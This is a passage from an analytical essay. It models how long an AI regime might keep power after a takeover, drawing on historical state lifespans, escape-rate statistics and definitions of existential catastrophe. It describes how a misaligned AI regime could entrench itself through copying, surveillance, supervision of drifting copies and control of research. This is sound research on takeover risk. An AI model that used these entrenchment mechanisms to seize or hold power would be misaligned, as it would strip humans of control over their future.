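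### Whether the argument applies after an AI takeover

Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their argument assumes people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. In most takeover scenarios, people have failed to do this, and the systems in power have goals nobody chose.

A computer can copy a misaligned system as exactly as an aligned one, and either can use nuclear power to survive a volcanic winter.

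The alignment step is less certain, because an AI regime would have to ensure that its copies and successors shared its goals. It could avoid part of this problem by running only copies of itself, but if its goals were selfish, the copies might turn against each other. Finnveden and colleagues raise this worry about emulations of human brains, since each copy might pursue its own happiness. A misaligned system may also understand its goals poorly if they emerged by accident during training. But once it had secured its position, it could spend centuries on the problem.

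An AI regime might also make less effort to last than the institution in *AGI and Lock-in*, which tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible. By definition, AI systems in state A can defend their power, but they need not care about holding it in a million years. This difference may be small in practice, because almost any long-term goal gives a regime a reason to stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that stability might need little deliberate effort once society has invented all major technologies, people no longer die of old age and AI systems can be given any goal.

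A new AI regime might still need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. Until it had automated this work, strikes and sabotage could threaten it, though they could not threaten the institution in the paper. The two-stage version of A can represent this by making new regimes easier to remove than consolidated ones.

Uncontested dominance is the assumption that fits AI takeover worst, because a takeover could leave several AI systems in power, with different goals and comparable strength. In that case, we can't use the argument that a dominant institution could suppress all rivals to infer how long any of these systems would last.

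### Drift in systems that keep learning

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea that AI would bring lasting stability. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) reviews the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which makes a case similar to that of Finnveden and colleagues. Hanson argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet it changes and "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning does not change.

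Resets and supervision could keep an AI system's goals stable even if those goals were spread throughout its knowledge rather than stored in a separate module. An exact earlier copy of the system could be restored to check on its successors, which no firm has ever been able to do with its founders.

Software rot is harder to dismiss. Programs often stop working because the machines, data and users around them change while the code stays the same. Error correction cannot fix this, because it preserves code that no longer works in its new surroundings. A regime could avoid the problem by keeping its surroundings from changing, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but only if no rival forces it to adapt. The reply to the drift objection therefore depends on the assumption that the regime is dominant.

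If the regime constantly resets a system to an old version, the system also cannot build up experience, so the regime has to let some systems keep learning for long periods. These systems would know more than their supervisors. Finnveden and colleagues expect the supervisors to prevent catastrophic actions, but not to judge every action correctly.

Even if an AI regime's values drifted, humans might not benefit. Drift would end the regime's control if its new values favoured giving up power, or if parts of the regime drifted in different directions and fought. But a regime could also change its aims completely and keep ruling. The rate of value drift is therefore not an estimate of ε, and even less so of the recovery rate r.

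Moral reflection might be a special case. Finnveden and colleagues accept that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it leads might converge on similar behaviour. If that behaviour included respect for human self-government, a reflective AI regime might hand power back to humans, though a regime that wanted to prevent this could refuse to do the philosophy.

### Competition between AI regimes

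Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks that lock-in is a real possibility but counts it among the weakest points in his own case that this century could be the most important in history. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, asks why past rulers who wanted to keep things as they were could not do so. He lists several reasons that technology could remove:

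- Rulers die, and much changes when they hand over power.
- New generations replace old ones and bring different values.
- Governments cannot monitor or control everything in their societies.
- Droughts, shortages and other natural events disrupt societies.
- Many governments want to improve people's lives, so they do not try to keep everything the same.

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is less likely to disappear. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside, and advanced technology would strengthen attackers as well as defenders. He gives three ways competition might end anyway. A society that automates research before others do could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another. Or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend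 than to attack.

Even if competition continued, the long-run outcome might be predictable. Karnofsky describes a future in which the most productive, ambitious and aggressive digital beings come to dominate the galaxy because they win most contests. Individual regimes would rise and fall, but the winners would always be the same type.

If competition keeps toppling AI regimes, a takeover model has a high escape rate but a low recovery rate, because another AI regime takes power after almost every fall. Evidence of such turnover would therefore not show that humans could regain control soon. Frequent wars could also raise the extinction rate μ.

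Hanson doubts that a single power would take over at all. He argues that MacAskill's case depends on one AI system improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, which he thinks is unlikely. This is partly an objection to the takeover rate λ, since estimating ε already assumes that the world is in A. But it also affects what A would be like, because without a sudden lead by one system, several AI powers are more likely to share control. Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues allow for the same exception.

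MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that lasting stability does not require a single ruler. Several powers could sign a treaty and build their military and police AI systems to obey it. They would need a way to verify that the systems were built this way, which might become possible if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal parameters. A balance of power could also last indefinitely if technology favoured defenders. MacAskill acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary because attackers found ways around them, but he thinks that the vast distances of space and the end of major inventions could make the advantage last.

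A commenter on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would undergo natural selection instead. The answer seems to depend on whether defence stays easier than attack for as long as the institutions exist, which nobody can settle now because the relevant weapons do not exist.

### Extending a short period of control

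An AI regime might build up to million-year stability gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruler could at first secure only a few decades and use them to invest in more stability. Forethought calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". In its example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then use those 20 to do the same for another 40, and so on.

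Whether this leads to permanent control depends on what "very likely" means at each stage. Suppose the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each stage.

| Stages completed | Years in power | Chance of surviving so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% |
| 14 | 163,830 | 49% |
| 50 | 11 quadrillion | 8% |

This regime would probably outlast everything humans have built, but it is not permanent, because its chance of surviving tends to zero as the number of stages grows. Its escape rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, which is too slow to pass the finite-sum test. To have a chance of lasting forever, the regime also has to become safer with each stage. If the chance of failure is 5% in the first stage and halves in each later stage, the regime has a 90% chance of never failing.

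This argument shows how a small initial advantage could grow, but it assumes that each stage gives the regime enough time to prepare for the next. That assumption would fail if a threat, such as a rapidly improving rival AI, grew faster than the regime's defences.

MacAskill does not claim this outcome is certain. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He also cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular regime does. Values could outlast an AI regime if another with the same values replaced it.

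### How long human states and rulers have lasted

Historical records show how long control has lasted, but only for human institutions. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied empires over more than three millennia and found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, so an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The sample contained 41 empires with a mean lifetime of 220 years, according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

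Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found a different pattern with a larger sample. They used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to study 324 premodern states over five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by comparison, keeps rising with age. According to an article on the website Resilience, the pattern for states appeared in two separate databases.

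| Sample | Duration | How the risk of ending changes with age |
|---|---|---|
| 324 premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | Some lasted for millennia | Rises for about 200 years, then stays flat |
| 41 empires (Arbesman) | Mean of 220 years | Flat |

Two other samples also fit a constant rate. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how old alien civilisations might be when humans first detect them, reports that the approximate lifetimes of past human civilisations fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years. It warns that the sample is neither representative nor unbiased. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes joint work with two colleagues, which found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate. Their half-life was 10 years, which corresponds to a mean of about 14 years.

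The disagreement about empires and states may come partly from sample size. Even if Arbesman's empires were a random sample, 41 cases would only narrow the true mean lifespan to between about 160 and 300 years, and a moderate rise in risk could easily go undetected in so few cases. The studies also count different things, since an empire can lose its conquests and end while the state at its centre survives.

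The risk of ending does not fall with age in any of these samples. This matters for AI takeover because permanence requires a risk that keeps falling. The evidence is stronger than it looks, because the early loss of weak states should by itself lower the average risk. If that risk stays flat or rises, either the states were about equally fragile or at least some of them became more fragile over time. The records therefore contain no sign that states in general became more entrenched the longer they lasted. But the records come from societies that had none of the technology in Finnveden and colleagues' argument.

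If AI regimes fell at the same rate as Arbesman's empires, each would have a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. The figure for Chinese emperors gives a rate of about 0.07 per year, but an emperor's reign is more comparable to one leader's time in power than to the life of a whole regime.

The emperors illustrate how control can outlast the people who hold it. Reigns averaged about 14 years, but the succession of emperors continued for more than 2,100. The recovery rate r is more like the rate at which the whole succession ended than the rate at which individual reigns ended, and the succession ended only once in this record. None of the historical samples can be used to estimate p, the share of escapes that would return power from AI systems to humans, because humans held power both before and after every collapse.

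### Causes of collapse that an AI regime might lack

The historical averages are relevant to AI control only if the causes behind them still apply. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts among the immediate causes of collapse. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could remove or greatly weaken the threats from foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies and internal rebellion.

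| Cause | Why an AI regime might lack it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | AI systems need not age, and copies survive accidents | Conflict between versions or copies |
| Coups | AI systems replace disloyal soldiers and officials | Systems whose goals have drifted |
| Popular revolt | The regime has far more force and can watch everyone | Dependence on human workers early on |
| Conquest | A world regime has no foreign enemies | Rival AI regimes, and eventually aliens |
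| New technology | The regime controls research, or little is left to discover | Inventions by rivals |
| Natural disasters | Copies and energy supplies exist in many places | Catastrophes that affect the whole world |

The most important difference between a world regime and past states may be that a world regime has no foreign enemies to conquer it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A single AI regime ruling the world would face neither problem, but one of several AI regimes could still face conquest.

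The evidence on succession is mixed. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Both could be true, because new leaders can change a regime's ideology without ending the regime, and most dictators may lose power for other reasons before they die of old age.

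Sandberg's result illustrates a more general difficulty. When several causes can end a regime, removing one leaves the regime exposed to the rest. Suppose four independent causes contribute equally to the collapse of empires, which last 220 years on average.

| Causes removed | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|
| None | 220 years |
| One of four | 293 years |
| Two of four | 440 years |
| Three of four | 880 years |

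To raise the mean lifetime to a million years, technology would have to prevent all but about one in 4,500 of the failures that ended past empires. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could do this, because copying and surveillance would counter most of the causes at once. If their argument holds for five of the six causes in the earlier table but not for rivals, the expected lifetime would be much shorter than a million years.

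Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study of premodern states, explains in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other shocks are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society. The study does not establish why states become more fragile over their first two centuries. If the reason is something that any large organisation develops with age, an AI regime might have the same weakness even if droughts and conquests could not harm it. A cause specific to humans, such as resentment of unfair treatment, would matter less to a regime that did not need human support.

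Some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but a researcher told the University of Exeter that they had to reinvent themselves to do it. This conflicts with the idea that a regime could become stable by refusing to change. A regime that stopped all progress would be safer from drift but less able to respond to a threat its founders had not foreseen. One that kept reinventing itself might survive longer as an organisation while gradually losing the values it was set up to protect.

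AI regimes could also fall for reasons that never threatened ancient empires, such as a software flaw that disables all of a regime's forces at once. Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity when it comes to protecting a dominant institution from attack, because a hack might cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. The historical rate of about 0.005 per year is therefore not a safe upper limit on ε, even though most arguments about AI regimes suggest a much lower rate.

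## Escape times when the rate is unknown

A modeller who takes seriously both the historical record and the case for million-year stability has a range of possible values for the escape rate ε. There are several ways to turn that range into an "expected escape time", and their results can differ by a factor of thousands.

If, for example, ε is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001 per year, the mean escape time is 5,050 years, because a regime lasts 100 years on average at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower. Dividing one by the average rate of 0.00505 gives 198 years, which would be right only if the rate were known to be 0.00505.

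### One range of rates, four summaries

Suppose that the probability for ε is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million per year. The rate then has a one-in-six chance of being in each of the six factors of ten in that range. A logarithmic scale suits a rate that comes from a barrier, because equal steps in B/N multiply the escape rate by equal factors.

A range of six orders of magnitude may be reasonable, since researchers have disagreed by more than that about better-understood risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that influenza research causes a pandemic, which differ by over seven orders of magnitude even though both come from the same simple model.

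| Summary of the same beliefs about ε | Value |
|---|---|
| One divided by the average rate | About 1,400 years |
| Median escape time | About 56,000 years |
| Mean escape time | About 7.2 million years |
| Chance of escape within 1,000 years | About 21% |

The average rate is (0.01 − 0.00000001)/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.00072 per year. Nine-tenths of this average comes from the highest rates, between 0.001 and 0.01 per year. The figure of 1,400 years therefore mostly reflects the possibility that AI regimes are fragile. The chance that a regime has fallen by then is only 23%.

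The mean escape time is the average of 1/ε, which is (100,000,000 − 100)/ln(1,000,000), or about 7.2 million years. Nine-tenths of this mean comes from the slowest tenfold range of rates, where average waits run from 10 million to 100 million years, although the rate has only a one-in-six chance of being in that range. Most regimes end much sooner, and only about 15% last 7.2 million years.

The other two figures depend on how much of the range lies above or below a given rate. At age t, most regimes with rates well above 1/t have fallen, and most with rates well below it are still in power. After 1,000 years, most regimes with rates above 1 in 1,000 have fallen. Those rates make up a sixth of the range, and regimes with them contribute 15 of the 21 percentage points. Slower regimes that happen to fall early contribute the other 6.

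By the same reasoning, the median should be near 100,000 years, because half of the range lies above 1 in 100,000. It is lower, at 56,000, because the slow regimes that fall early outnumber the fast ones that hang on. Between a few hundred years and about 10 million, a simple formula is accurate:

```
chance of escape by year t ≈ (ln(t/100) + 0.577) / 13.8
```

The 13.8 is ln(1,000,000), the width of the range, and 0.577 is Euler's constant. Each tenfold increase in t adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of escape, which is 37.5% after 10,000 years, 54% after 100,000 and 71% after a million.

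### A small chance that the rate is zero

The range so far excludes an ε of exactly zero. Anyone who thinks that permanent AI control is possible should give that case some probability. If the probability is 1%, and the other 99% is spread over the same range as before, the results are:

| | No chance that ε is zero | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape within 1,000 years | 20.8% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
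| Median escape time | 56,000 years | 60,000 years | 121,000 years |
| Mean escape time | 7.2 million years | Infinite | Infinite |

If the probability that ε is zero is positive, even one in a trillion, the mean escape time is infinite, because the system never escapes when ε is zero. Two modellers can therefore agree almost perfectly about the next thousand years and still have arbitrarily different mean escape times. The median stays finite as long as the probability that ε is zero is below one half.

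Observation would take a very long time to settle whether ε is zero. A modeller who initially gives a 1% chance that ε is zero should raise it to only 1.3% after seeing a regime survive for 1,000 years, to 3.3% after a million years, and to 39% after 100 million years.

### Rates with a gamma distribution

An infinite mean does not require any probability on zero. Statisticians often describe an unknown rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The average rate is α/β, and a larger α concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average. The density is

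```
β^α · ε^(α−1) · e^(−βε) / Γ(α)
```

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. A regime with rate ε survives to age t with probability e^(−εt). To get the overall chance of survival, multiply this by the density and integrate over all rates:

```
chance of no escape by age t
    = β^α/Γ(α) · ∫ ε^(α−1) · e^(−(β + t)ε) dε
    = β^α/Γ(α) · Γ(α)/(β + t)^α
    = (β/(β + t))^α
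```

This is the Lomax distribution. *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) obtains it in the same way and gives its mean as β/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1. When α is 1 or less, the regime is still certain to fall eventually, but the mean time until it falls is infinite, because rates close to zero have enough probability to make the average of 1/ε infinite.

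All four cases below have an average rate of 0.001 per year.

| Distribution of ε | Escape within 1,000 years | Median escape time | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 500 | 42% | 1,500 years | Infinite |
| α = 1, β = 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 years | Infinite |
| α = 2, β = 2,000 | 56% | 828 years | 2,000 years |
| Known rate of 0.001 | 63% | 693 years | 1,000 years |

The gamma case approaches the case of a known rate as α grows. *Colossal Brownian yet non-Gaussian diffusion in a periodic potential* (2021), which uses the Lomax distribution for the sizes of random kicks to a particle, also notes that this distribution approaches an exponential for large α.

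### Regimes that seem to grow more secure with age

If the escape rate is constant but unknown, with a gamma distribution, the survival curve is the same as for the earlier regimes whose own escape rates fell with age as a/(b + t). A modeller therefore cannot determine from the lifetimes alone which explanation is right.

In the gamma case, each regime's escape rate stays constant. Regimes with high rates fall early, so the survivors are mostly those with low rates. In the example with six factors of ten, regimes with rates above 1 in 1,000 per year make up 17% of new regimes but only 2% of those that last 1,000 years. The average escape rate among these survivors is about 0.00009 per year, an eighth of the starting value. The median remaining time rises from 56,000 years for a new regime to about 240,000 years for one that has lasted 1,000 years.

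This is an instance of the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for 300 years, for example, will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. The writer Nassim Taleb attributes the effect to such things gaining strength from the shocks they survive. Toby Ord shows in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that it can occur without any gain in strength. An atom of an unknown radioactive isotope is just as likely to decay tomorrow as it was yesterday, but an observer who sees it survive for a long time should conclude that its isotope is probably long-lived.

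Ord's main example is a constant rate that is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. For large t, the chance of surviving to age t is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the median time remaining is about equal to the current age. He finds that older objects can have longer expected futures even if each one becomes more fragile with age. This happens if the rate rises as a fixed power of age and its scale is unknown in the same way, but not if the rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. An AI regime could therefore be slowly weakening while an observer who knew only its age became more confident that it would last.

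The effect also fades if the rate cannot fall below some positive floor. In the working example, the floor is 1 in 100 million per year. The average rate among survivors approaches this floor after about 100 million years, and surviving longer then provides almost no further reassurance. Ord points out that the economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to discount rates, which give less weight to later benefits. If the right constant discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate declines over time.

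A mixture of constant rates can even produce a chance of lasting forever. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) studies a mortality model in which one part of the risk of death declines exponentially with age. This part produces the same pattern of deaths as if each individual started life with a random number of clocks, possibly zero, each with the same constant chance per year of ringing, and died when the first one rang. Individuals with many clocks tend to die early, so the survivors have fewer on average.

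This applies to the earlier regime whose escape rate started at 0.01 per year and declined by about 2% a year, which gave it a 61% chance of never falling. A population of regimes with constant rates would have exactly the same survival curve if 61% of them had a rate of zero, 30% had a rate of 0.02, 8% had a rate of 0.04 and the rest had higher rates. The same curve can therefore describe regimes that all start out vulnerable and mostly become permanent, or a population in which most regimes are absorbing from the first day and the rest never get safer.

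According to Ord, inspecting each object closely, or experimenting repeatedly on a single one, would distinguish these explanations. Nobody could rerun an AI takeover, so a modeller would have to examine the mechanism, for instance whether the regime was adding safeguards or repairing them faster.

### No escapes in no years of observation

When an event has never happened, statisticians can still put an upper limit on its rate. If escapes occur at rate ε, the chance of seeing none in N years is e^(−εN), which equals 5% when εN is ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/N would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of producing no escapes, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, with N as the number of operations.

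The rule works well for some existential risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which puts the rate of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 per year. Using the same survival record with other thresholds, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also warn that survival so far gives no such bound for dangers that our ancestors did not face.

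For ε, N is the number of years in which anyone has observed an entrenched AI regime. That number is zero, so the bound 3/N is infinite and the rule excludes nothing. Years of human control do not count towards N, because there was no AI regime that could have fallen. Even if such a regime existed, fifty years of observation without an escape would only put ε below 0.06 per year, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years. The rule never gives a lower bound, so it could not show that escape was possible.

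With little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, the distribution that a modeller starts from. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new medical dye given to 167 patients, none of whom has a serious reaction. Priors that statisticians regard as neutral give 95% upper limits on the risk ranging from nearly zero to 1.8%. With ten patients, the limits would range from nearly zero to 24%. With no patients, the estimate is just the prior, and anyone estimating ε is in this position. Beard and colleagues similarly argue that evidence about existential risk in general is too sparse to correct a poor prior.

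A modeller might use a deliberately cautious value, but which value is cautious depends on the question. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Taking the upper bound from the rule of three as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues estimated 5.3% from a prior based on expert advice and the test's full record. The bound overstated the false-positive rate and so understated her chance of having the disorder.

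Similarly, a high value of ε is cautious when checking whether the escape arrow can be left out, but incautious when estimating how long people might live under AI control.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several estimates. For example, if observers watched a regime for N years and none of six possible causes ended it, the upper bound on each cause's rate would be 3/N. These bounds add up to 18/N. But the regime as a whole also had no escapes in those N years, so the bound on its total rate is still 3/N.

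### How risk compounds when the rate is uncertain

A commenter on Ismam's post objected that its Markov chain treats each rate as known, whereas Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the underlying rates. The commenter argued that the chain therefore overstates how quickly risk compounds for a civilisation that has survived so far.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the same objection to forecasts of nuclear war. If the chance of war is known to be 5% every year, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6%. If 5% is only a first estimate, which forecasters would lower after decades of peace, the chance of avoiding war rises to 17% in the post's example. With more realistic inputs, treating the rate as uncertain lowers the chance of war within a century from 76% to 57%.

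The effect of not knowing the rate in Ismam's chain depends on the horizon. At the constant rate that Ismam derives from Ord's 1-in-30 estimate for engineered pandemics, the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years is 29%. But the estimate might reflect a one-in-ten chance that the world is vulnerable, with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe per century if it is. The chance of catastrophe in the first century is then still 1 in 30, but the chance over 1,000 years is only about 10%, and it can't exceed 10% however long the horizon.

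The objection therefore barely affects the chain's 17.8% risk for the first century, because Ord's estimates cover that period directly. It applies to the 194-year expected wait, which depends heavily on later centuries and would be longer if the chain allowed for uncertain rates. As a remedy, Ismam's post suggests drawing the estimates at random from a distribution and running the model many times.

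In such a simulation, each run has to use a single draw of the rate ε throughout. If the program draws a new ε every year, high and low draws average out within each run, and every regime behaves as if its rate were the average, 0.00072 per year.

| Horizon | Escape if each run keeps one rate | Escape if the rate is redrawn every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 years | 21% | 52% |
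| 10,000 years | 37.5% | 99.9% |

The same mistake can distort estimates of final outcomes. Suppose that every escape returns power to humans, so r equals ε, and that the extinction rate under AI control is 0.0001 per year. Using the average escape rate gives an 88% chance that recovery comes before extinction. Averaging the chance over the whole range of rates gives 33%, because extinction is likely to come first for most rates in the range.

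Keeping one rate per run still assumes that the rate is constant within each run. A commenter on the nuclear war post cautions against assuming a constant rate over long periods, since the underlying risk may change. For an AI regime, a modeller can let the rate vary with the regime's age and draw its starting value and speed of decline once per run.

### What to report

The probability of escape by a stated date is the most useful result, because it stays finite and someone might actually want to know it. The median is a reasonable second figure. Ord considers medians less sensitive than means to the far tail, where lifetimes are much longer than any in the data, but he advises caution with extreme percentiles.

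Neither figure is independent of the range, so a modeller should recalculate both with different limits.

| Range of ε per year | Escape within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million | 8.6% | 31% | 5,600 years | 110,000 years |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million | 5.8% | 21% | 56,000 years | 7.2 million years |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion | 4.3% | 16% | 560,000 years | 540 million years |
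| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million | 0.8% | 6.9% | 180,000 years | 8.7 million years |

Across the first three rows, the lower end of the range falls by a factor of 10,000. The mean escape time rises about 5,000-fold and the median 100-fold, but the chance of escape within 1,000 years only halves. The last row shows that this chance is much more sensitive to the upper end. Evidence about fragile regimes therefore matters most for forecasts of the next few centuries, while the median and mean depend most on evidence about the most durable regimes. A modeller who gives any probability to ε being exactly zero should state that probability separately and leave out the mean.

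## What "permanent" can mean when escape is possible

A modeller might forecast a 21% chance of escape within 1,000 years and still not know whether to call AI control permanent, because people use the word differently. The choice of definition matters most in discussions of existential catastrophe, where permanence often separates the worst outcomes from disasters that humanity recovers from. The main definitions of existential catastrophe and lock-in differ in how they treat escape, and a regime can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

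### Definitions of existential catastrophe and lock-in

The best-known definition of existential risk is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2013: a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the two definitions essentially equivalent and notes that Ord also intends the loss to be permanent.

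Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test Bostrom's definition on two totalitarian regimes. The first rules the Earth for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the start of the regime, when humanity lost its potential, rather than at the eruption. The second regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, and it is unclear whether the definition covers it. Excluding it seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other existential catastrophe. But if it counts as one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

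"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. If a takeover leaves a 1% chance of full recovery and the future is otherwise worthless, it destroys 99% of the expected value. Losing that 1% chance later would be another existential catastrophe, because it would destroy all the expected value that remained. A successful escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

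Finnveden and colleagues call an institution very stable if it has a very high probability of lasting for a very long time. They consider a feature of the world locked in once its long-run form has gone from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Neither definition requires certainty, and a locked-in feature can be good or bad.

These definitions contain three separate claims about escape:

- **No path back.** Humans can never regain control. This is the literal reading of "permanent" in Bostrom's definition.
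- **No return within T years, with a stated probability.** This is what stability amounts to once someone puts numbers on "very high" and "very long".
- **Loss of most expected value.** A return may be possible, but the future is worth much less on average than it was before the takeover.

Greaves shows why the literal reading does not work well outside a model. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing could reduce it, because a freak quantum fluctuation might in principle undo any disaster, even extinction. A global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would also leave this potential intact.

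Potential could also be measured by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too, since some dictatorships would last because people failed to act that way. She concludes that the most useful reading of "potential" is equivalent to expected value. A row of zeros in a rate matrix is still a legitimate modelling choice, but it can only approximate a claim about the real world.

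### Three regimes, three answers

Three regimes show how widely the claims can differ. A sealed regime has an escape rate ε of zero. A million-year regime has a constant escape rate of one in a million per year. A hardening regime, from the earlier example, has an escape rate that starts at 0.01 per year and halves about every 35 years. In all three, every escape returns power to humans, so p is 1 and the recovery rate r equals ε.

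| Chance that AI control has lasted | Sealed regime | Million-year regime | Hardening regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 1 million years | 100% | 37% | 61% |
| 1 billion years | 100% | Almost 0% | 61% |

The sealed regime is permanent by every definition, and it is an existential catastrophe if life under it has little value.

Humans are certain to escape the million-year regime eventually if they survive. But if "permanent" means a 95% chance of no return, the regime counts as permanent for any horizon up to about 51,000 years, roughly ten times as long as recorded history. Anyone alive at the takeover would be very unlikely to see an escape.

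The hardening regime is less likely than the million-year regime to survive its first 500,000 years, but more likely to survive any longer period. Which of the two is more permanent therefore depends on the time horizon.

At the start, the hardening regime fails the 95% test for any horizon longer than about five years. If it survives for 114 years, its chance of never falling reaches 95%, so it passes the test for every horizon. It has then become locked in, though no particular event in year 114 caused this.

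This gradual change is hard to fit to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which applies to events. If the future that humans could regain were endless, the takeover itself would destroy about 61% of that future's expected value. In worlds where the regime survives, the chance of ever recovering then drops from 39% to 6.5% over the next century, and no single event accounts for the drop. Splitting state A into a shaky state and a permanent one creates such an event, but its date is an artifact of the model.

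People under AI control might also not know which kind of regime they faced. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, they would expect a much worse future, but the discovery would not have made it worse. Greaves therefore judges an event by what it would cause, not by what it would reveal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone knows. In a takeover model, learning that ε is zero should change the modeller's estimate of ε without moving the world to a new state.

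### How much of the future is lost

The expected-value definition requires an estimate of how much a takeover would cost. A simple version counts the share of the future that humans would spend under AI control. It rests on three assumptions:

- Humans do not go extinct before the future ends, T years after the takeover.
- Every year of human control has the same value, and years under AI control have none.
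- Once humans regain control, they keep it.

With a constant recovery rate, AI control is still in place t years after the takeover with probability e^(−rt). Adding up these probabilities over the whole future gives the expected number of years under AI control, and dividing by T gives the share:

```
expected years under AI control = ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to T
                                = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

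expected share of the future    = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)
```

For the hardening regime, the calculation uses its own survival curve in place of e^(−rt).

| Length of the future | Sealed regime | Million-year regime | Hardening regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100% | 99.95% | 62% |
| 1 million years | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| 1 billion years | 100% | 0.1% | 61% |

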